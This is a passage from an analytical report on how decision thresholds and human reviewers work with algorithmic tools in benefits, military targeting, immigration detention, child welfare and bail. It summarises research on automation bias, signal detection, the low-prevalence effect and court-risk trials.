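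Proxies also get worse with use. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". Claimants who intend to cheat may learn that the agency checks payroll records and take cash jobs instead. A growing share of the remaining mismatches then comes from honest people whose employers pay late.

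Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a related claim in the same decade. According to Campbell's law, the more officials rely on a social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. If managers judge caseworkers by the overpayments they find, a caseworker has a reason to record the cleaner's late wages as an overpayment. If the developers later train the system on closed cases, it will learn from that false entry.

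Daily quotas are particularly damaging to thresholds. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent and a commander wants 50 new targets a day. On a day when only 30 sites reach the threshold, staff must either report a shortfall or fill the list with sites rated at 75 or 70 per cent. If they fill the list, the evidence needed for a strike depends on how many sites scored highly that day. One Israeli intelligence officer reportedly described this happening with Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza. A daily number is safer as a maximum, based on the hours reviewers have, than as a quota.

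Some important facts are not included in the score. A system can give two sites the same score of 84 per cent when the evidence for one is a day old and the evidence for the other is ten years old. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) attributes to the United States the strikes on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people. The building had once been part of a naval base, but maps had shown it as a school since at least 2013, according to ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026). An organisation can set a maximum age for each type of record and send every case that relies on an older record to a reviewer, whatever the score.

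### The US military's casualty cut-off value

For more than a decade, the American military used a threshold for expected civilian casualties to determine how far up the chain of command a proposed airstrike had to go. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) called this threshold the non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value. If the estimate for a strike exceeded it, the command had to send the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless the rules of engagement delegated the decision. Adams (2017) noted that this put approval far above the commanders in immediate control of the fighting.

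The number began partly as a way to let strikes go ahead. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, headed a drone operations cell on the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. He told Defense Daily that a military lawyer stopped a strike that day on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because nobody could prove who the four people around him were. Commanders afterwards wanted a limit agreed in advance, so that if it was six and four people were present, a lawyer would have no reason to object.

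The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, though Gersten gave it as 30 for Osama bin Laden. *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (Military Times, 2016) reported that commanders could accept up to ten civilian casualties in several areas, on a scale that depended on the target's value and location. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) attributed the variation between regions to politics. The law of war was the same everywhere, and the Joint Chiefs' instruction described its method as a way to apply policy limits beyond what the law required.

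Whether a strike fell below the cut-off value depended on the estimate, and the instruction excluded people walking or driving past, weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions from it. In March 2017 a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. A lower cut-off value would not have added those people or the explosives to the estimate. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, told Defense Daily that his team had used old census figures for Iraq in 2003, and that the military did not compare predicted deaths with actual ones.

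The review above the threshold may have been weak as well. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a limit of 15, and said that Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". Officers may have asked only about strikes they expected him to approve, and the need to ask may have discouraged other strikes. Even so, a senior reviewer who never refuses delays decisions and creates a record of who was responsible, but does not stop errors.

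The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value in 2018, with little public attention, and later said it had been neither effective nor useful. Critics of a zero limit had argued that it prolonged wars and gave the enemy time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, replied that civilians fared better where the number was low. He also said he would worry less about the limit's removal if the military had a reliable way of learning from its errors. The Pentagon had reason to distrust the number, but commanders still used the same unreliable estimates after 2018. Removing the limit did not improve the estimates, and it took away a fixed point at which somebody had to ask a superior.

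### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to advise its officers whether to detain people facing deportation. The tool weighs the danger a person poses and how likely they are to flee. According to The Intercept (2020), it originally had four possible outputs: detention without bond, detention with the possibility of bond, release, and referral to a supervisor.

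On 5 June 2017 ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said in a statement published by Defense One (2018) that the change brought the tool into line with a presidential order on immigration enforcement. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

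Officers could still release people against the recommendation. Hausman compared decisions just before and after the change, and estimated that it cut releases, including those on bond, from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

The drop was steeper in New York. According to a court declaration filed by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU 2020), there were 2,227 releases in 13,532 cases before the change (about 16 per cent) and 109 in 6,788 afterwards (under 2 per cent). This comparison covers several years, so it reflects the wider crackdown as well as the software. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* concluded that officers in the New York area had subjected even low-risk immigrants to blanket detention. Hausman's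 narrower comparison gives a better estimate of the software's effect, although it cannot separate the effect of the missing recommendation from that of ICE's changes to the flight-risk scores.

A government may lawfully decide to detain more people, but here it carried out that decision through a tool that still presented its output as an assessment of individual risk. An officer or judge who read "detain" could have taken it for a finding about the person. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such policy changes openly, like any others. *The Human Factor* counted 19 versions of the algorithm between 2012 and 2016, before the 2017 edit. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first to make the algorithm's method public, eight years after ICE began using it.

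### Controlling changes

ICE's tool and Yorke's experiment show that controlling the threshold alone is not enough. ICE changed what the tool could recommend, and Yorke changed the prompt while the threshold stayed at 0.99. An organisation should apply the same procedure to any change in the threshold, the possible outputs, the rules for sending cases to people, the data sources, the model or its instructions. Before approving a change, it can run the old and new versions on last month's cases and count which outcomes differ.

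The larger benefits agency might record its move to the higher threshold like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Higher threshold for sending claims to a caseworker, from 1 March |
| Owner | Director of benefit payments |
| Reason | 20 caseworkers cannot review 6,700 claims a month |
| Expected effect each month | 3,340 fewer reviews; 2,940 fewer honest claimants investigated; 400 more frauds missed |
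| Alternatives rejected | Hiring 20 more caseworkers; a 30-minute check |
| Evidence | Comparison on February's claims; model version and exclusions noted |
| Expiry | 31 August, when the old threshold returns unless the director renews the change |
| Publication | Reason and expected effects on the agency's website; exact threshold to the auditor |

The owner of a threshold should be a named person with the authority to accept its consequences, and should not be the manager whose volume figures improve when it moves. Written reasons for the threshold matter most when the real reason is a shortage of staff, because they let a minister or legislator see that more money would change the decision. Yorke proposes a similar record for public bodies, which would also state what nobody has tested. The rules in the 37 British and European policy documents Yorke examined left important choices about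 measures and acceptable thresholds to the organisations themselves. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be tested against thresholds defined in advance, but does not set those thresholds.

A log should keep every version of the settings, so that an investigator can find out which ones applied to a given case. It also exposes changes that nobody formally made. In February 2025, two senior US officials proposed major changes to the military's programme for reducing civilian harm. The DoW Inspector General (2026), who audits the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), found that the Secretary had announced no decision on the proposals. Parts of the department had nevertheless stopped funding the programme's data platform and lost or reassigned many of the programme's staff, and its steering committee no longer met. If a rule had kept the old arrangement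 in force until the owner signed a new one, those responsible would have had to defend the cuts or reverse them.

Temporary settings should have expiry dates so that they don't outlast the emergency by default. A commander may have good reason to lower a threshold during an enemy offensive, but three months later the staff may regard the lower threshold as normal. The stricter setting should return automatically on the expiry date, so that keeping the looser one requires a new decision.

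Fraudsters and enemies can adapt to a threshold they know, which justifies withholding the exact number and the data that feed it. This risk rarely justifies hiding the ratio of costs, the expected errors or the fact that a change was made. Knowing that ICE's tool could no longer recommend release, for example, would not have helped anyone manipulate its results. Armed forces will have to keep more secret than a benefits agency, but they can show the full record to a legislative committee or an inspector general with the necessary clearance.

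## What reviewers catch and miss in experiments

Once the threshold sends a case to a reviewer, control depends on whether they notice and reject a wrong recommendation. Experimenters can measure this catch rate directly because they plant the errors. However, many participants are students or members of the public doing simplified tasks.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the system missed

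Researchers divide automation bias errors into commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem the system did not report. The benefits caseworker would make a commission error if he suspended the cleaner's payments as the system recommended, even though a payslip for two months' work was open on his screen.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the flight and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red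 zone. Half had the computer aid. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Participants knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report, while those without it missed 0.18. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent. Only one of them followed none.

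The aid still improved performance overall. Participants who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events that the aid handled well and lost about six on the other 12. At those rates, an aid that was wrong more than about one time in five would have lowered performance. The one-in-five figure is rough, because Skitka scored some events more leniently than others.

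Participants relied heavily on the aid even though, on average, they thought it reported about 81 per cent of events, when it actually reported 94 per cent. Excessive faith in the computer therefore does not explain these errors. Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Later experiments suggest three ways people come to follow a wrong instruction. Some do not fully check the other information, some see that it contradicts the instruction but discount it, and some look at it without taking it in. A log showing that the caseworker opened the payroll record would therefore not prove that he considered what was in it.

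Skitka also tested 144 students who worked either alone or in pairs. Having a partner did not reduce either kind of error. The partner also had arithmetic problems to solve, however, so a colleague whose only job is to check might do better. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions had no clear effect. Participants who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid had failed to report.

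Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave similar opportunities for error to pilots used to computerised cockpits. Attempts to make the pilots feel more accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, though this may be because careful pilots tend to feel accountable. Pilots were also prone to "remember" seeing indications they had expected but which had not been there. An investigator should therefore be cautious about a reviewer's account of what he checked.

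### Ability to detect errors and willingness to object

Reviewers can raise their catch rate by getting better at recognising wrong recommendations, or just by objecting more often. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be a reviewer's catch rate and F the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.75) is about 0.67. The first measure, d′, measures how well a reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and is zero for someone who is guessing. The second, c, is the reviewer's criterion, which is positive if the reviewer is reluctant to object and negative if the reviewer objects readily. The formulas assume that a reviewer's suspicion follows one bell curve for right recommendations and another of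 equal width for wrong ones, which is only approximately true.

| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Ability (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Caseworkers in the earlier example | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| The same caseworkers, objecting more readily | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| More able caseworkers | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Caseworkers who toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

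The first row uses the benefits agency's 20 flagged claims. Caseworkers rejected six of the 12 wrong flags and two of the eight correct ones. If their manager warned them about missing errors, they might move to the second row. Their catch rate would rise from 50 to 75 per cent, but they would also reject half of the correct flags and be no better at telling the two apart. To reach the third row, they would need more skill, more time or better information. An agency that reports only its catch rate cannot tell which of these changes occurred.

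The second row may still be the right choice. If wrongly suspending a payment is much worse than missing an overpayment, the agency should want its caseworkers to object readily, even if they are no more skilled.

### When wrong recommendations become rare

As a system improves, its reviewers see fewer errors, which makes the remaining ones harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists now call this the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

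Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a large American hospital over nine months. Half of the added images showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1 per cent of all the cases the radiologists read were cancers. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12 per cent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory.

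The false alarm rate was 20 per cent in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance. The two formulas give a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to call a case suspicious when cancer was rare. Their measured ability was also lower in the clinic (1.37 against 1.79), but with so few cases that gap may also be chance. The two settings differed in other ways too. Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should if anything have been more motivated with apparently real patients, which would have improved the clinic results.

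People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects before deciding that nothing is there. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes how people both search for less time and need stronger evidence before reporting a target.

Some reluctance to object is rational when errors are rare. Suppose an oddity in the records appears in 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, a case with the oddity has an 89 per cent chance of being wrong. If only one in 100 is wrong, the chance is about 7 per cent. Under the threshold formula, objecting is then worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless objection. Bombing a bakery is clearly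 more than 12 times as bad as an hour's delay, so the targeting analyst should object. Missing a cancer is also far worse than calling back a healthy woman, so the mammography result suggests that professionals do not reliably adjust for how bad a missed error would be.

Better software can still make the combination of software and reviewer safer, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose wrong recommendations fall from 100 to 10 in every 1,000, and the catch rate falls from 88 to 70 per cent because errors have become rarer. Reviewers would then miss three errors in every 1,000 recommendations instead of 12. A manager who assumed that the catch rate would stay at 88 per cent would have expected them to miss only about one.

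Reviewers may also miss a rare kind of error even when errors overall are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Game players are not professional screeners, but real reviewers face a similar mixture of common and very rare errors. A caseworker who rejects false alarms about late wages every day may still overlook the first claim in which the system has merged the records of two people with the same name.

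The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Planted targets worked better. In the paper's first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and a T was present in one trial in ten. Adding 50 trials with feedback, all or half of which contained a T, helped the students find more of the Ts in the other trials without causing more false alarms.

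Later experiments in the same series had students look for two letters. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Planting a letter seemed to help by making it look more common, since feedback alone did not explain the benefit. Seeded errors may therefore improve a reviewer's work as well as test it, but mainly for the kinds of error the organisation thinks to plant. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found, however, that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

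### Advice that fits a stereotype

Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. When researchers instead compare an algorithm's advice with the same advice from a human expert, they may find no automation bias. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and they followed it about equally whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. They may have relied too much on both sources, so this result does not show that they resisted bad advice.

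The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Researchers call this selective adherence, which means following advice when it matches a stereotype and questioning it otherwise. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

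These experiments cannot show how often caseworkers do this with real claims, but they do identify a harm that an overall catch rate would conceal. Suppose the benefits system wrongly flags ten claimants from the majority and ten from a minority. Caseworkers stop six of the wrong flags in the first group and three in the second. Their overall catch rate of 45 per cent does not reveal this difference. Of the 11 claimants who wrongly lose their payments, seven come from the minority. The system treated the two groups alike in this example, so the unfairness comes entirely from the human check. The agency can find it only by calculating catch rates separately for each group.

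### Identifying aircraft in nine countries and at West Point

Experiments on national-security decisions have had more mixed results. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

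Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence.

Changing an answer is not necessarily an error, however. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, even without a time limit. A person who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively trained. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how background affects people's readiness to take advice than of whether they can tell good advice from bad.

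*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. The analysis of errors used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18 per cent for the public. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the adviser was described as well tested, but the description made almost no difference to the comparable members of the public.

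Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but their study cannot establish this. They did not assign anyone to receive that education, and the cadets took part three years after the public, when AI tools were far more familiar. Cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The difference in errors remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores and background in AI, so something else about the cadets or the timing must have mattered. The cadets were also future second lieutenants taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, so their results are a limited guide to how a tired staff officer would perform in a war.

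The study also examined algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Cadets and the public both failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure probably overstates the problem. The number of rounds used is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the calculation seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

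Rejecting correct advice can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A commander who trains analysts to distrust the software may therefore find that they accept fewer of its errors but reject more of its correct advice.

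In all these aircraft experiments, the advice only identified an aircraft as friend or enemy. A system built on a language model can also give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, and these results do not show how well people would resist such an explanation.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the lowest, a person can take over when the system fails; at the next, the person detects its errors; and at the highest, the person and the system do better together than either would alone. Skitka's participants did better with the aid than without it, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Their score of 88.67 was barely above the 88 events that the aid handled correctly on its own. An airline might reasonably see this result as a success for the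 aid, while a regulator might reasonably see it as a failure of human oversight.

The relative skill of the person and the system also matters. Suppose the software is right in 90 per cent of cases and a reviewer working alone in 80 per cent. If the reviewer always follows their own judgment, the combination is right in only 80 per cent. The reviewer can improve on the software only by recognising the cases in which it is wrong, which usually requires information the software did not have.

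Easy tasks can hide problems that appear in harder ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no low-prevalence effect in a search for lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy and people made few errors. The experiments also differ in how easily participants could check the advice. Skitka's students had accurate gauges but were busy with the joystick. A caseworker may have more time but must telephone an employer to check, and an analyst may have no accurate source at all.

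Experience can make reviewers better or worse at catching an automated aid's errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Other research found that seeing an aid fail affected people more strongly than seeing it work. Reviewers who never learn the outcome of their cases do not see these failures. Skill in the job offers only partial protection. In one experiment with mammograms, wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, though the less experienced were more likely to follow them. More experienced pilots were reportedly more prone to errors of omission.

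High stakes do not guarantee that reviewers catch errors either, because people can take a decision very seriously and still miss the detail that should have stopped it. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more wary of algorithms as decisions became more serious. But the radiologists missed more cancers in what they believed were real patients than in a laboratory exercise, and making pilots more accountable did not reliably make them more careful.

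The targeting analyst works under several of the conditions in which participants did badly. If the system is good, wrong targets are uncommon, and the analyst can often check a target only against the sources the system used. After a strike, the analyst may never learn that the target was a mistake. The benefits caseworker has a better chance of learning about mistakes because claimants can appeal, but only if the agency tells caseworkers which of their decisions the tribunal reversed.

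## What judges and caseworkers do with scores in practice

Officials may catch more errors than students in a laboratory because they know their work and often have information that the software lacks, or fewer because they are busy, tired or afraid of blame. Studies of real decisions can help settle this, but researchers cannot plant wrong recommendations in real bail cases and seldom know for certain which recommendations were wrong.

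### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court can find out whether that person misses a hearing or is arrested again, but nobody learns what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects child protection agencies, which may hear nothing more about families they decide not to investigate, and benefits agencies, which learn nothing about claims they never examine.

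Judges are hard to compare with an algorithm because no one knows how the defendants they jailed would have behaved if released. Suppose judges release 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of the 80 commit misconduct. If all 100 had been released, the number could have been anywhere from 12 to 32, depending on the 20 who stayed in jail. An algorithm that would have released a different 80 might therefore be much better or much worse than the judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. When they filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possible cases, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. Any firmer conclusion needs a research design that makes up for the missing outcomes.

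### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that a child will enter foster care or that someone will report the family again. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

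Because of a fault in the tool, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, and screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

The screeners clearly took notice of the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it was introduced, but the rate rose from 58 to 71 per cent among cases whose correct score put them in the mandatory category. But they did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases it labelled mandatory, and only 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

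Screeners did better when the tool understated the danger. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

The result for false alarms is only limited evidence that screeners catch errors. They rejected 43 per cent of the mistaken mandatory labels, but they also rejected 34 per cent of mandatory labels overall. A "mistaken" label means only that the correct score was below 18, and a child with a correct score of 17 may well need a visit. The screeners' decisions also don't prove that they noticed anything wrong with the scores, because they knew what the caller had reported, and a worrying call could prompt an investigation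 whatever the score. Such an investigation protects the child but does not alert the agency to a fault in its software.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners could still open the original records, which held the correct information, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. Newer staff who have always worked with a score may not do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. If it had displayed its inputs, screeners might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

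Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined the same tool in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. According to the summary of their findings in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding it. A smaller gap between groups does not prove that individual decisions were more accurate, since mistaken overrides can also narrow the gap.

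### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. They largely avoided the problem of missing outcomes by linking children to statewide hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family.

The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. It randomly assigned whether the team discussing a household could see its scores. Teams of about five social workers listened to the new allegation, checked the score if they had it, and decided together whether to send an investigator. The workers knew that the score mainly summarised the family's history with the agency and left out the new allegation.

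Children whose teams could see the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this result is less certain (p = 0.068). They also did slightly better, by 0.05 standard deviations, on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. If the tool had no effect, a difference in the index at least this large would arise about one time in 20 (p = 0.046). When teams tried to look up the score but the tool was temporarily unavailable, the children did no better than the control group, which supports the view that the score made the difference.

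Teams with the score seem to have chosen better which children to investigate among those with similar scores. Their notes suggest that they paid more attention to what the score left out, such as recent changes in the family. They did not investigate more families, or investigate high-scoring children more often. Many high-scoring families had recently been investigated, so another visit might have achieved little.

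Predicting risk is different from measuring how much good an intervention would do, as Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain for bail in *Triage Score*. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail. It does not show whether bail would prevent the defendant from offending, make no difference, or make offending more likely. An official who disregards a high score may therefore have predicted the risk correctly and decided that acting on it would not help.

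In Colorado, the tool may also have reduced racial disparity in workers' decisions to investigate. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to face an investigation when workers did not have the tool, but the rates were similar when they did. However, only 170 Black children were in the trial, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate rests on modelling, because the law and practical constraints ruled out letting the tool decide by itself.

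### Bail decisions with and without a score

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that decision-support tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in the rest. The assessment uses age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime. A formula turns these predictions into a recommendation either to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail.

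Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed how this design gets round the missing outcomes. Let TN be the share of all defendants whom the judge releases on a signature and who commit no new offence. Let FP be the share who have to post bail but would have committed no offence without it. Because chance makes the two groups alike, the total, TN + FP, should be the same in both. It follows that

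FP (with score) − FP (without score) = TN (without score) − TN (with score)

Researchers can count the defendants who go free and stay out of trouble, both when the judge has the score and when the judge does not. If the count is 600 of every 1,000 with the score and 590 without it, ten fewer people per 1,000 faced needless bail because of the score, although researchers cannot identify them. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so defendants must not know whether the judge saw it.

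In 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge's decision matched the recommendation 70 per cent of the time when the judge did not see the assessment and 75.5 per cent when the judge did. The judge's accuracy did not improve significantly. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, though there were some signs that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

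The tool never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed, but that range still showed that the tool would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did. For new crime, the judge working alone was the better choice if a needless bail order was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new offence. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. These are interim results from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and Grimon and Mills note that the trial's earlier analysis covered only one judge.

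In a second trial of the same tool, in four Utah counties, judges decided from paper files without a hearing and were harsher than the tool. Imai and colleagues report that in 53 per cent of all cases decided without the tool, judges imposed cash bail where it would have recommended release. When judges had the recommendation, they imposed cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 46 per cent of all cases. Overrides in Utah therefore usually meant imposing cash bail, whereas judges in Dane County usually overrode the tool to release someone. These raw figures do not show whether the judges or the tool were right.

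A recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no new information. Kentucky's judges already had risk scores when, in June 2011, the state began recommending leniency for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that these recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. One possible reason is that judges face less serious consequences for a mistake when a recommendation supports their decision. Judges followed the recommendations unevenly, and Albright found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. The study measured decisions, which can always be observed, so it avoids the problem of missing outcomes but cannot show whether the decisions were better.

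Angelova and colleagues cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia among research showing that judges often override algorithms. Overrides in sentencing are particularly hard to assess because a sentence may lawfully serve several aims. A judge who gives a lenient sentence to a young defendant with a high score may have misjudged the risk, or may have decided that youth makes the defendant less to blame.

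### Which judges improve on the algorithm

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. This makes it easier to tell whether an override was a mistake. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

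The court's rota assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released almost everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct and extended the line to 100 per cent to estimate how many defendants would commit misconduct if all were released. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score. They could then compare every judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. This comparison separates skill at predicting misconduct from a preference for leniency.

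Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Sixty-nine per cent did worse than if they had picked people to release at random, though this figure has a standard error of 14 points. The results depend on correct extrapolation, but under a more cautious method, which extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

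This seems to contradict the Dane County trial, in which the tool alone did worse than the judge. That may be partly because the two studies compared different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool with its own threshold, which was stricter than the judge's, so it imposed more needless bail. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness and tested only how well the judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. A tool that ranks people well can still do harm if its threshold is badly set.

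### What makes an override useful

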